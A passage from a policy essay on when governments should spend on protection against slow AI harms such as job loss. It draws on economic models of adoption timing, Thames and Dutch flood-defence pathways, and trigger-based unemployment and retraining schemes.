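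If the new technology grows by 3.8% a year instead, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster growth, surprisingly, calls for slower adoption, because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it. Faster growth also makes a short delay matter less, since most of the benefit lies far in the future.

Private firms would move faster than this, because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman would tax each sector's use of the technology by the expected harm to everyone else. A single tax rate would slow adoption but could not change which sectors adopt the technology first. That matters where the most harmful uses are also the most profitable, as disinformation might be for a social media company. In such cases, they suggest barring the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until the risk looks low enough.

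### Learning by using AI

All of this assumes that the planner learns at the same rate no matter how little AI is in use. Gans (2024) calls this "lab learning" in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, and asks what happens if people can discover harms only by using AI. His model has two periods, and the more AI is used in the first, the more likely officials are to learn before the second whether it is harmful.

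An example with invented numbers illustrates the effect. Suppose that in each period AI brings a benefit of 1 and, if it is harmful, does damage of 3. Officials value the second period at 90% of the first. If they could learn nothing, they should adopt AI only if they thought the chance of harm was below one in three. Now suppose they put the chance at 45%, but full adoption would reveal whether AI is harmful and they could then withdraw. Their expected loss in the first period is 0.35. They should still go ahead, because the 55% chance of keeping a safe AI's benefit in the second period is worth about 0.50 today.

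The highest chance of harm they should accept is

(1 + w) × b ÷ (d + w × b)

where b is the benefit, d the damage and w the weight on the second period. Here it comes to 49%. (Gans's January 2024 manuscript prints a minus sign in the denominator, but its own algebra gives a plus.)

If adoption cannot be reversed but officials can still learn more, both optimists and pessimists should adopt AI only partially. Officials who put the chance of harm at 30% should adopt it at about 59% of full scale, though they would adopt it everywhere if they had nothing to learn. Those who put the chance at 35% should adopt it at about 46% of full scale rather than not at all, because what they learn may justify adopting the rest.

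The table gives Gans's results for the first period, compared with a world in which officials can learn nothing.

| | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Officials learn by using AI | Faster | Optimists slow down; pessimists may speed up |
| Officials learn without using AI | No change | Optimists slow down; pessimists do not change |

So the two analyses differ mainly over how people learn about harms. Acemoglu and Lensman defend their assumption by saying that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. That is plausible for a tool that helps attackers break into computers, which a laboratory can test, but much less plausible for slow harms. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of Gans's work, lists disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to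 assess without real deployment. Laboratory tests can also miss how people adjust. Gans notes that generative AI may demotivate students by making their work harder to assess, but may also give them new, personalised ways to learn over the longer term.

For lost work and dependence on AI, then, Gans probably has the better account of learning, but Acemoglu and Lensman's worry about irreversibility still applies. This combination falls in the top right of the table, where officials should allow some adoption but not everywhere at once. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that society might learn something from early use, which could justify trials in a few sectors. In Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans also called for more small-scale experiments to find harms while people can still limit the damage.

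Gans also treats spending on social security, education and cyber defence as a kind of insurance, because it reduces the damage if a harm proves real. In his model, where adoption is reversible and officials learn by using AI, this insurance partly replaces learning, because officials gain less from discovering a harm early if it would do less damage. A ministry that already funds generous unemployment benefits therefore has a weaker case for adopting AI quickly to learn how it affects jobs.

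### Paying to be ready

Delay is safer for a government that can act quickly once it decides to. If waiting locked in 100 of the 200 in harm from the first example, it would be worth 16, less than the 20 from building now. But if officials spent 5 in advance on hiring staff, drafting rules and collecting data, they could respond sooner, and only 40 would be locked in. Waiting would then be worth 35 after subtracting the cost of preparation.

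Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, build a programme on this idea. They start from four assumptions. AI might bring a change as large as the industrial revolution within ten years. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do or how best to govern them. Some government oversight will be unavoidable, because the technology will have military uses. And the institutions needed for that oversight take years to build. They conclude that governments should avoid strict rules for now but prepare to write good ones.

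Much of what they propose would cost the public little. They want developers to publish their safety policies and report more sensitive information to the government in confidence, with auditors checking what the developers say. They point out that an abandoned federal reporting rule would essentially have required about five companies to send an email every few months. They also want legal protection for employees who report dangers, and better security against the theft of AI models.

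The larger sums would go to people and testing. Winter and Bullock want Congress to give CAISI a legal mandate and more money, and they want governments to hire more experts than they currently need. Private pay can be many times higher than public salaries, so they also suggest a reserve corps of outside specialists whom the government could call on in an emergency.

They also want rules that officials can update easily. California's vetoed bill SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months of the legislature passing it, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the base model behind one of the best reasoning systems. A regulator could have changed the threshold quickly, without waiting for legislators to pass a new bill.

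The programme is radical because of its budget. Winter and Bullock would have governments spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on keeping options open. They argue that even if a measure has a 95% chance of being useless, a 5% chance of improving the most important transition in history would repay the cost a thousand times over.

That doesn't follow unless the improvement is large. A 5% chance of a tiny benefit is worth even less than the benefit itself. Option value also has a ceiling. In the example above, preparation is worth at most 20, because at any higher price officials would do better to build the safeguard immediately. The argument shows that governments should be willing to pay for readiness long before they are sure they will need it, but not how much they should pay. This may matter less in practice, since the measures on Winter and Bullock's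 list come nowhere near requiring an unlimited budget.

Their list fits sudden hazards better than slow ones. It deals almost entirely with the most advanced models and the companies that make them, and those companies cannot tell a labour ministry what has happened to junior office jobs. A version for slow harms would include funding for surveys that follow the same workers and AI users over many years, access for public researchers to developers' conversation records, and spare college places so that retraining could expand quickly.

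An obvious worry about any such programme is that regulators with new powers will find reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock reply that most of their proposals only help governments gather information, and that elected politicians can supervise the agencies. They leave out broader emergency powers because governments could use those to entrench themselves. That restraint is essential for anyone worried about people losing their say over institutions, since citizens don't necessarily control a government just because it is more capable.

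### Protection that does not depend on the forecast

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think the expected-loss method is unworkable for AI. In the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will spread gradually, as electricity did, and that people will remain in control of it. Forecasters of AI risk have neither records of many earlier cases, which insurers use to price car accidents, nor known rules, which poker players use to work out their odds. Their estimates are personal judgements and often differ by factors of ten or more. The effects of restricting AI are just as uncertain, and officials may not know whether a restriction would raise or lower the risk.

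Narayanan and Kapoor consider slow harms far more important than catastrophes if AI is a normal technology. They list job losses in particular occupations, growing inequality, the decline of the free press and the erosion of trust. They compare these with the accumulating harms Kasirzadeh describes, but say her account relies heavily on hostile actors such as cyberattackers, while they are concerned about ordinary people and companies using AI to pursue their interests. They also doubt that the harms from such use would threaten humanity's survival.

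Narayanan and Kapoor would spend on resilience, meaning society's capacity to deal with harm when it comes, rather than rely on forecasts. They think three groups of measures would help whatever happens. Governments can strengthen the free press and fair labour markets, which other shocks threaten too. They can fund research and hire technical experts. They can also set up early warning systems, require reports of harmful incidents and protect whistleblowers. Narayanan and Kapoor cautiously favour a fourth group, which includes openly released models and more competition among developers. Their caution is because these measures could make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

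They call the first three groups "no regret" policies, but a policy that helps in every future may still cost more than it is worth. A ministry choosing between a subsidy for local newspapers and a larger labour survey needs some idea of which harm is more likely or worse, and the essay offers no method for deciding. Its objection to probabilities is also weaker for lost work than for the loss of human influence over institutions, because earlier waves of automation provide a rough guide to the first and nothing comparable exists for the second.

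*AI Is Not Normal Technology* also objects that gradual early effects do not show that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies. Yet it accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be correct, because strong defences matter even more if AI is unusual. The case for resilience can therefore hold even if change is fast, but the case for waiting would be weaker because there would be less time to learn.

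Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, show more precisely where the money could be spent. They describe a chain of events: a developer creates a system, the system spreads, somebody uses it in a harmful way, a first harm follows, and that harm leads to wider damage. Most rules for developers act on the first two steps, and they become harder to enforce as training gets cheaper and more people can build a given system. Bernardi and colleagues therefore want more spending on measures that act on the later steps, which they call adaptation. They use the word broadly, to include stopping a harmful use before it happens.

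They give the example of a criminal who uses AI to write deceptive emails. A company can make its employees' contact details harder to find, so that the criminal sends fewer emails, which they call avoidance. It can also train employees to recognise the emails that still arrive (defence) and keep false documents on its servers, so that stolen files are less useful (remedy).

A society is resilient, in their terms, if it can keep identifying risks, choosing responses and checking whether the responses work. That capacity is useful against unforeseen harms, but it has to be fast enough. They point out that societies took decades to act against smoking after people widely understood its effects. They also warn that a major disruption to the labour market could cause enough anger and instability to make it harder to deal with than the early stages of automation.

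### Resilience as a national advantage

While these arguments justify government spending on safety as caution, Brian Jackson of the research organisation RAND justifies it as a way to compete. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026), he argues that the benefits of developing advanced AI first will build up over years, as will the costs of accidents, misuse and lost jobs, and that the country that does best in the long run will be the one with the largest benefits left after subtracting those costs.

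He describes four futures between universal abundance and human extinction. All four assume large benefits from AI, but the costs differ:

- The costs are small, because most incidents are local and cheap.
- Larger incidents and wider job losses consume most of the benefit.
- The costs slightly exceed the benefits, with frequent disruption and perhaps widespread labour unrest.
- The damage is nearly catastrophic, and incidents in one country repeatedly hurt others.

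In the middle two futures, a small advantage in managing risk can change who wins. Jackson illustrates this with a country that gets advanced AI later than the leader but suffers 5% lower costs. Suppose AI brings each country 100 a year and costs the leader 96. The leader keeps 4 a year and the follower, with costs of 91.2, keeps 8.8. Even if the follower starts ten years late, it catches up a little over eight years after it starts. If the leader's costs are 102 instead, it loses 2 a year while the follower gains 3.1.

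The result depends on costs being almost as large as benefits. If AI costs the leader only 20 a year, a 5% saving is worth 1, and a follower that starts ten years late would need 800 years to catch up. Jackson presents his figures as notional and does not claim to know which future is coming. For a finance minister who expects the first one, the competitive argument adds little.

His proposals are fairly cheap. Companies can limit how fast an AI agent may act and what it may access, and can plan how to keep operating if an AI system fails. Operators of power grids and other infrastructure can keep older or manual systems that work without AI. Firms may underinvest, though, because even if they protect themselves, a careless firm's failure can still reach them through shared networks. Governments may therefore have to coordinate this protection, even where private companies own the equipment.

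Jackson leaves out how costs and benefits fall on different people within a country, so his argument can't be used to decide who should pay. His totals also don't clearly include a gradual loss of influence that causes no accidents or unrest.

### Whether quiet years teach anything

The case for waiting is weakest when officials learn little by waiting. In the first worked example, they were certain to learn the truth. Suppose instead that they have only a one in four chance of learning it, and otherwise learn nothing. The gain from waiting then falls from 36 to 9, and waiting stops being better once it locks in more than 22.5 of the 200, rather than 90.

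The same test applies to the regional retraining service, for which each year of delay lost about £35 million of expected protection. Suppose the service cost £200 million, none of which could be recovered. If a year's study had a one in five chance of showing that the region did not need the service, it would save £40 million on average, and the delay would be just about worthwhile. If the chance were one in ten, the study would save £20 million on average, and officials should start the service at once.

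Slow harms are likely to fall at the unhelpful end of this range. Acemoglu and Lensman's planner grows more confident with every year that passes without a disaster, which makes sense if a disaster would be obvious. But a slow harm is hard to see in its early years, so years without visible harm should reassure officials much less. Bernardi and colleagues add that AI often causes harm less directly than cigarettes do. By the time the evidence is convincing, much of the loss may be permanent.

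Officials may also set a standard of proof that slow harms cannot meet in time. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) notes that Governor Gavin Newsom and several members of Congress from California opposed SB 1047 partly because nobody had yet observed the harms it aimed to prevent. That bill concerned catastrophes. If funding required observed damage, measures against harms that leave no clear record would be even harder to justify.

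Rapid adoption would not necessarily solve the problem, even though officials in Gans's model learn most when AI is in use everywhere. To detect a slow harm, researchers usually need to compare people who use AI with similar people who do not. If every school adopts the same assistant in the same year, researchers can no longer make that comparison.

Defenders of waiting can reasonably reply that the money should go toward learning more during the wait. In the example, raising the chance of learning the truth from one in four to one in two is worth 9. A government could introduce AI tutors in some districts two years before others, and pay researchers to follow the pupils in both. Such trials would reveal more than waiting for complaints, although a few districts cannot show what happens to a national job market when every employer changes at once.

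The weak evidence also matters less for flexible measures, where the money can be recovered. Officials gain little from delaying these, even if they would learn a lot by waiting, so they should buy them early. Expensive measures with only one use are worth postponing, provided the harm is not becoming permanent in the meantime.

A more political difficulty is that governments may accept the advice to wait and ignore the rest. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, concede that governments have invested too little in resilience. Building resilience requires new laws, public money and cooperation among many agencies, and they think the US federal government is bad at all of this. Restrictions on AI companies are more tempting because a president can impose them alone and the companies bear most of the burden. They still prefer to repair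 ordinary policymaking, but until that happens, the realistic alternative to a large early commitment may be very little protection.

### Whether resilience protects human influence

General resilience can soften the loss of work, but it is less clear how it would help people who are losing their say over institutions. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that those institutions may keep working efficiently. A tax office run by AI could survive cyberattacks and power cuts without being accountable to the public. Resilience that keeps services running could even make such an arrangement more permanent.

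Resilience also depends on people being able to notice a problem and make institutions respond. If AI systems produce the evidence, assess the options and carry out the decisions, the harm may include the loss of that ability, which a cash reserve would not restore.

Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that the scenario is unlikely, because organisations keep many layers of human control and don't give important decisions to systems until they have worked well on less important ones. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that resilience should protect the foundations of democracy, and they borrow a definition under which a resilient system keeps its feedbacks and identity as well as its function. By that definition, an efficient tax office that no longer responds to citizens has failed.

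But a record of good performance is exactly what would gain an AI system authority here. Bernardi and colleagues describe institutions that hand over more decisions to AI because it seems more efficient or effective, without anyone intending harm. As the work becomes harder for people to check, the institutions may also turn to AI auditors.

Bernardi and colleagues give examples of protections more specific than general resilience, without endorsing any of them. Governments could limit automation in high-stakes roles until the systems have proved trustworthy. They could require a person to take part in certain decisions and audit an AI's proposals before acting on them. If a system did harm in its role, an agency could remove it from that role, much as competition authorities undo corporate decisions that hurt consumers.

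Several of these protections would have to start early. A government can require human approval fairly cheaply while it still employs people who understand the work. Ten years after the last of them has left, it would have to recruit and train a new profession to apply the same rule, or ask people to approve decisions they cannot judge. In terms of the worked example, waiting would lock in a large share of the loss, and in that case option value favours acting now.

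Jackson's manual fallbacks suggest one way to do this at moderate cost. A benefits office could keep deciding a small share of its cases without AI, which would keep its staff in practice and give researchers something to compare the AI's decisions with. Work would be slower, and the office would spend more on wages every year. Its staff would also need the authority to overrule the system, since practice alone would give them no influence over it.

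## The case for building in stages, as flood defence programmes do

Advice to wait is incomplete without a way to tell when to stop waiting. Flood engineers have had to work one out, because they know the sea is rising but not how fast, and a large barrier can take decades to plan and build. Building too early ties up money that a city needs for other things, and building too late leaves the city exposed to flooding.

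Flood defence planners use an *adaptation pathway*, a planned sequence of measures, each of which starts when a measured value reaches a level set in advance, called the *trigger*. A government that treated slow AI harms this way would agree on the whole sequence now, pay for the first stage, and commit money to later stages only as evidence came in.

### How the Thames plan sets its dates

After the floods of 1953, Britain took 30 years to plan and build the Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates across the river in east London, and to improve the walls and embankments that work with it. In 2012 the Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, published a plan for the rest of the century called Thames Estuary 2100. *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future* (Ramsbottom and Reeder, 2008) explained the plan's method while it was still being prepared.

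The planners began with the causes of rising risk, such as climate change, ageing walls and new building on the floodplain. For each cause they chose indicators that they could measure, including the sea level and the number of times a year that operators close the Barrier. They worked out the threshold for each indicator, meaning the value at which the existing defences would no longer give the required protection. Then they listed measures that could restore it and estimated each one's lead time, counting planning as well as construction. The last safe date for a decision follows by subtraction:

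decision date = date the indicator reaches its threshold − lead time

The trigger is the indicator's expected value on the decision date, so it lies below the threshold. Nobody can be sure when the indicator will reach the threshold, so Ramsbottom and Reeder use the early end of the plausible range. Suppose the sea will probably reach a critical level in 2080 but might do so in 2070, and a new wall takes 15 years. The government should then decide by 2055, although the best estimate alone would allow it to wait until 2065.

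Barrier closures show how one stage leads to the next. Operators close the gates when a high tide would otherwise overtop the walls upstream. As the sea rises, they will have to close them more often, which leaves less time for maintenance and makes the Barrier less reliable. Ramsbottom and Reeder assumed a limit of 70 closures a year. Before closures reach the limit, engineers raise the upstream walls by half a metre so that the gates can stay open on more tides. Later they raise the walls another half metre, and then they build a barrage across the river. The Environment Agency has since adopted a stricter limit, an average of 50 closures a year.

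The planners also keep alternative building sequences available in case the sea rises faster than they expect. This costs money now, because councils have to reserve land that only one of the sequences would use, and engineers have to design foundations that can carry a heavier wall later.

Hall, Harvey and Manning extended the sequence to 2300 in *Adaptation thresholds and pathways for tidal flood risk management in London*. The most cost-effective pathway they found involves moving the Barrier 17 km towards the sea if the mean sea level rises 2 metres. Because the condition is a sea level, a future government can still use it to decide what to do if today's forecasts are wrong by decades.

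Finally, the Environment Agency reviews the plan's indicators every five years and updates the whole plan every ten, according to its *Taking an adaptive approach*. If the sea rises faster than expected, the agency usually keeps the planned wall heights and changes only the deadlines for reaching them.

### What the first full review changed

The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021) reports monitoring results from Southend, near the mouth of the estuary. The sea there rose by an average of 1.4 mm a year between 1911 and 2018, but by 3.6 mm a year between 1990 and 2018. The next 10 cm would take about 71 years at the long-run rate but about 28 at the recent rate, or less if the rise keeps accelerating. The agency chose to plan for a range of futures that included the highest of the new official projections.

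The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* sets out the new dates.

| Step | 2012 plan | After the review |
|---|---|---|
| Raise defences upstream of the Barrier | by 2065 | by 2050 |
| Raise defences downstream | by 2040 | by 2040 |
| Time needed to plan the downstream work | 5 years | 10 to 15 years |
| Decide on the Barrier's replacement or upgrade | by 2050 | by 2040 |
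| Have the new or upgraded Barrier working | by 2070 | by 2070 |

The upstream defences are due 15 years earlier than before. The agency also brought forward the Barrier decision, but did so to leave enough time for planning and approval. The new or upgraded Barrier is still due in 2070, so the time allowed between decision and operation has in effect grown from 20 years to 30. The deadline for the downstream walls is also unchanged, but planning for them has to begin between 2025 and 2030 instead of in 2035, even before allowing for construction. Officials who monitored only the sea would have missed the Barrier and downstream changes, so a pathway needs regular checks on its lead times as well as its indicators.

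In 2012 the agency had favoured either upgrading the existing Barrier or building a new one at Long Reach, but the review reopened that choice. The costs and benefits of all the options were much closer together in the agency's later figures, so it kept them all open, including flood storage and a barrier near Tilbury, and will reassess them by 2030.

The Thames plan is good evidence that a public body can revise a long programme without starting again. It is weaker evidence about funding, because no government has yet had to pay for the new Barrier, and the largest costs on the Thames will come after March 2036. The government has committed £7.9 billion of capital to flood defences over the ten years to that date, according to a ministerial statement in Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 9th June 2026* (2026), but it left much of the day-to-day funding to future spending reviews.

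### A protected fund that still falls short

The Netherlands has tried to make funding for flood defence more secure. Its Delta Programme, which began in 2010, covers flood protection, fresh water and the adaptation of towns and farmland to extreme weather. According to Envisioning, a secondary source on public institutions, the law provides for a permanent commissioner, sets safety standards, and reserves a fund for water projects.

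The safety standards define how much protection the government has promised, so officials can calculate its cost. The Delta Commissioner sends the government a proposal every year, as the Water Act requires, and makes any shortfall public. The Delta Fund, which pays the national government's share of the work, amounts to €2.1 billion in both 2026 and 2027, according to Officiële Bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's official publications site.

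Officials also review the whole strategy every six years. Regional water authority HHNK's *Delta Program Review Highlights the Need for Additional Measures and Decisions* describes how the latest review sorted choices into those that still hold, those that need adjusting and those that need an alternative. The storm surge barriers will reach the end of their lives in the second half of the century. In Deltaprogramma's *Het leven in de Nederlandse delta gaat ingrijpend veranderen* (2026), officials say preparations to replace one of them, the Maeslantkering near Rotterdam, must start now. They also want to reserve riverside land soon so that engineers can widen the rivers later.

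This is about as strong a commitment as a democracy makes to a slow hazard, and the fund is still well short of what it needs. An undated Delta Programme page gives the smallest estimate of the shortfall. *Choosing, sharing and adapting*, the Delta Programme's summary of its 2026 programme, gives a larger one. The latest figures come from the province of Zuid-Holland, which the local broadcaster Omroep Archipel reported in November 2026 in *Provincie vraagt Rijk om oplossing voor tekort van 12 miljard euro*.

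| Source of the figures | Available to 2050 | Needed to 2050 | Gap | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delta Programme, earlier page | €27.4bn | €30.8bn | €3.4bn | 89% |
| Delta Programme, 2026 | €29bn | €38bn (± €4bn) | €9bn | 76% |
| Province of Zuid-Holland, November 2026 | €28bn | €40bn | €12bn | 70% |

The estimates may use different price levels and starting years, so the trend is approximate. Even so, nearly all the growth in the gap comes from higher costs. Officials found that more dikes needed upgrading than they had thought, and the province also blames rising seas, sinking land and more expensive construction. Reserving a fund prevents the money from being spent on other things, but it does not increase the fund when the work expands.

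On 7 September 2026 the commissioner, Co Verdaas, called for the Netherlands to spend at least 2% of GDP on flood defences, fresh water and climate-proofing. It now spends about 1%, or just over €11 billion a year, according to DutchNews' *Netherlands must double water spending, delta commissioner warns* (2026). Even spending 2% would not prevent all the damage. The Delta Fund accounts for less than a fifth of current spending. Much of the rest comes from other public bodies, including regional water authorities that raise their own taxes.

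Verdaas compared the 2% to the NATO norm for defence spending, in an interview quoted in Joop's *Bollenteelt ten dode opgeschreven als gevolg van de klimaatcrisis*. Such a norm is easy to explain and makes a government's neglect visible. But the amount it requires rises and falls with national income, while the cost of protection depends on the sea, so the country would still need the pathway to judge whether 2% was enough.

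The government's response was mixed. The province of Groningen noted that the national budget, published eight days later, made less money available in the longer term for climate adaptation and fresh water, according to Westerwolde Actueel's *Reactie provincie Groningen op de Miljoenennota 2027* (2026). In October the cabinet announced an extra €18 billion for infrastructure, most visibly roads, bridges and railways, but also the IJmuiden pumping station, which keeps four million people dry. In the same announcement, the cabinet conceded that the Delta Fund and the transport fund did not have enough money for all its ambitions, according to Blik op Nieuws' *Mega investering van 18 miljard euro voor onderhoud en vernieuwing*. Only the cabinet and parliament can fill the funding gap that the commissioner reports.

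Late delivery can hold back a staged programme, as can a lack of money. The Dutch freshwater programme is the closest parallel to a slow AI harm, since drought causes small losses every year that are hard to value and easy to ignore. It is also the part that has gone worst. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Implementation of freshwater measures delayed* (2026) found that nearly three quarters of the measures it examined from the first phase (2015 to 2021) finished late. The average delay in the main rivers and lakes was three years. Spending reached €513 million against a budget of €365 million. One of the late measures was a system for continuously measuring the flow along a stretch of the Rhine delta. It arrived four years behind schedule, and a delay like that undermines a pathway that relies on monitoring.

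Delays also make a fund hard to manage. Dutch officials had scheduled more work than the Delta Fund could pay for because they expected some of it to be delayed. Then the main dike programme improved and spent its full budget in 2025, so officials had to move €225 million from 2027 to 2026 to cover the difference.

The auditors found that measures often kept to schedule when the minister shared the cost and regional authorities joined the planning early. An AI retraining programme would likewise depend on colleges and local councils that a finance ministry does not run.

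Other countries may struggle to copy the Dutch institutions. Envisioning lists among their preconditions a national threat that no party disputes and a legislature that gives up annual control of the money. Slow AI harms are not yet such a threat, and few legislatures would give up that control for a hazard whose size experts dispute.

### Triggers for lost work

Several recent proposals would bring triggers to AI policy, mostly for unemployment. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, published in April 2026, includes safety nets that expand automatically when disruption from AI crosses thresholds fixed in advance, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Warns AI Could Hit Jobs, Taxes, and Society All at Once*. An anonymous critique, ylhtools-web's *Policy Analysis*, objects that the paper does not say who would define the measures of displacement. This omission is serious because it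 leaves the main decision for later, as would a flood plan that promised a higher wall once the water was "too high".

The Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act, an American bill not specifically about AI, is more exact. Senator Ron Wyden introduced it in July 2025. According to congress.wiki, a site that summarises legislation, the bill would turn extended unemployment benefits on and off in each state, and nationally, based on the average unemployment rate over three months, and the federal government would pay their full cost. Congress expanded benefits by emergency law during the pandemic, in March 2020, but the Office of Senator Bennet (2025) argues in a summary supporting the bill that those programmes did nothing to prepare the system for the next recession.

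A trigger based on total unemployment has a large practical advantage, because nobody has to prove that AI caused a particular job loss. A clerk who loses a job needs the same help whether the cause is AI or a recession. OpenAI's paper refers to "industry-specific displacement", and Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* warns that this could repeat the narrow eligibility rules of Trade Adjustment Assistance, a defunct American programme for workers hurt by foreign trade.

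A trigger based on total unemployment can miss a severe loss in one occupation. Suppose clerks make up 10% of a region's workforce and a tenth of them lose their jobs. Unemployment rises by at most one percentage point, which may not be enough to reach the trigger. Young people who never get a first job because employers have stopped hiring juniors may not qualify for unemployment insurance, although the bill would create a separate jobseeker allowance.

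The trigger might also start the wrong measure. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* points out that unemployment insurance exists to replace income temporarily and was not designed to carry an economy through structural change. Extra weeks of benefits help a clerk who will be rehired when a recession ends. A clerk whose occupation is disappearing also needs retraining, which takes much longer to set up. A pathway for lost work should therefore have separate triggers for benefits and retraining.

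Cash benefits suit automatic triggers because the law can specify the payment in advance, an existing agency can deliver it, and officials can stop it when the indicator falls. *AI is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn't* (Evermore, 2026) takes a compatible view, that policymakers can act without knowing the scale or pace of displacement. Reaching the Thames trigger, by contrast, obliges officials to make a decision but does not start construction. That is sensible for a barrier, because officials cannot undo its construction if the forecast proves wrong. Retraining colleges fall somewhere between cash benefits and barriers.

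### Capability thresholds in developers' frameworks

AI developers already use their own triggers. Several leading companies publish safety frameworks that define *capability thresholds*, such as the ability to substantially help someone make a biological weapon. Each company commits to stronger safeguards if tests suggest that a model has reached a threshold, usually before releasing the model.

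Capability thresholds can give earlier warning than unemployment figures, because a model must be able to do a job before employers can replace people with it. But a test of one model cannot predict how many employers will use it, or whether they will dismiss people or give them different tasks. Thresholds also work less well for slow harms, which depend on what millions of people do with many models, than for harms that a few people could cause with a single model.

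The two kinds of trigger also differ in who controls them. Statistical agencies normally measure unemployment and gain nothing from a high or low figure. A developer sets its own thresholds, often runs the tests, and may have to delay a product if its model reaches a threshold.

A government could use test results and then labour market data to decide when to begin each stage of a retraining scheme. When tests showed that models could do most of a clerk's tasks, it would draft the scheme and sign agreements with colleges. It would open the first training places when vacancies for clerks fell by a set amount, and add more when clerical employment fell. Each stage would cost more than the one before but rest on stronger evidence.

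### When a measure is already late

The most important limit of building in stages is that a harm can grow too fast for the next measure to be ready in time. Suppose AI has displaced 1% of a region's clerks, the share doubles every year, and officials believe the region can cope until it reaches 8%, which will happen in three years. A retraining service that takes four years to set up would open a year too late, when the share was 16%, even if officials approved it today, with the share at only an eighth of the threshold.

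Officials could easily fail to notice. The share rose from 0.5% to 1% over the past year. If they assumed it would keep rising by half a percentage point a year, they would expect it to reach 8% in 14 years and think they had ten years left to decide. Ramsbottom and Reeder warned that indicators are unlikely to change in a straight line, even for floods.

For a steadily doubling indicator, the right trigger is

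trigger = threshold ÷ 2^(lead time ÷ doubling time)

In this case the trigger is 8% ÷ 2⁴, or 0.5%, which the region passed a year ago. The table gives the trigger for other speeds and for a measure that takes only one year.

| The share doubles every | Trigger with a four-year lead time | Trigger with a one-year lead time |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.03% | 2% |
| 1 year | 0.5% | 4% |
| 2 years | 2% | 5.7% |
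| 4 years | 4% | 6.7% |

The lead time also has to include the time it takes to notice the rise. If the figures come out six months late and officials look at them once a year, they could lose a year and a half. Adding that to the four years lowers the trigger from 0.5% to about 0.18%, which might be indistinguishable from zero in a labour survey. A three-year construction delay like the Dutch one would lower it further. The Thames timetable of five-yearly reviews would be too slow here, because a share of 0.4% at one review would be 12.8% at the next.

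These figures strengthen the case for paying for preparation in advance. Suppose the retraining service again costs £200 million, and officials can cut the remaining lead time from four years to one by spending £20 million of that on preparation. The trigger would rise from 0.5% to 4%, giving them three more years of evidence before they commit the other £180 million. If displacement stalled at 2%, they would have spent only the £20 million. In the example, where the share is already 1%, this works only if they finish the preparation within two years.

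Flood planners reserve land for a wall they may never build so that they can still build it if they need to. Keeping options open in this way is a stronger argument for early spending on AI safety measures than the trigger for the next stage, because it holds even if officials have misjudged how fast the harm will grow.

### Indicators that lag or can be gamed

The example assumed that officials know what share of clerks AI has displaced. In practice, many available figures measure something else, often late. Employers can stop hiring juniors long before they dismiss anyone, and people who lose work may not appear in benefit claims figures. An opinion article in Common Dreams notes that the number of unemployed Americans had climbed sharply over a year while claims stayed relatively flat, and argues that many workers cannot get into the benefits system. If that is right, a trigger based on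 claims would have missed much of the rise.

Supporters of pathways would reply that triggers should use early signs, such as vacancies for junior staff, employers' hiring plans or how much office work firms give to AI. This is a good reply, but the earliest signs usually have the weakest connection to the harm. Vacancies also fall when interest rates rise, and firms may give a lot of work to AI and still keep all their staff. A trigger sensitive enough to detect the start of a real decline will sometimes set off payments or programmes when the labour market is fairly healthy.

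The number of false alarms officials should accept depends on how much the stage costs. If the first stage costs 10 and starting it late would cost 60, it is worth starting whenever the chance that the decline will continue exceeds one in six. If the next stage costs 45 and starting it late would also cost 60, that chance should be at least three in four. Early, unreliable signs should therefore trigger only cheap steps.

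Even physical indicators are sometimes hard to interpret. The Environment Agency's review found that river flows had been increasing, but natural variation made it difficult to tell whether the change would last. The agency also counted 39% more commercial properties in the plan's area, partly because it had improved its data.

Bills on AI layoffs that American states are considering could cause a similar jump. New Jersey's would require employers to give 90 days' notice when they lay off more than 25 people because of AI, with penalties of up to $3,000 per affected employee, according to MultiState's *AI Workforce Protection Bills Emerge as States Weigh Job Displacement Risks*. California, Pennsylvania, Illinois and Minnesota are considering similar disclosure rules. The notices would be useful data, but the first year's total would reflect the new law as much as any change in the labour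 market.

Employers and governments could also have reasons to distort these figures, whereas the sea level does not depend on who pays for the wall. A firm that wanted to avoid giving notice might lay off people in smaller groups or blame a reorganisation. A finance ministry that must pay more when unemployment reaches 6% would save money if statisticians changed the definition.

Some safeguards are fairly cheap. A legislature can write the threshold and the definition of the indicator into law, as the Dutch did with their safety standards, and give the measurement to an independent statistical agency. It can also require two of four indicators to cross their thresholds, so that nobody can control the result by distorting one. However, a second confirmation may take months, which officials would have to add to the lead time.

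Dependence on AI and the loss of human influence over institutions are harder to monitor than lost work. An office that keeps deciding some cases without AI could compare the results from year to year to see how dependent its staff have become. To track human influence, an agency might record how often officials overrule an AI system's decisions. But a falling rate could mean that the system has improved or that officials have stopped checking. To tell the difference, auditors could insert known errors into the system's decisions and count how many the officials catch.

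Agencies can easily drop soft indicators like these when other work is urgent. The Environment Agency had planned to survey public attitudes to flood risk for its ten-year review. It cancelled the survey because of the coronavirus pandemic but still reported the sea level.

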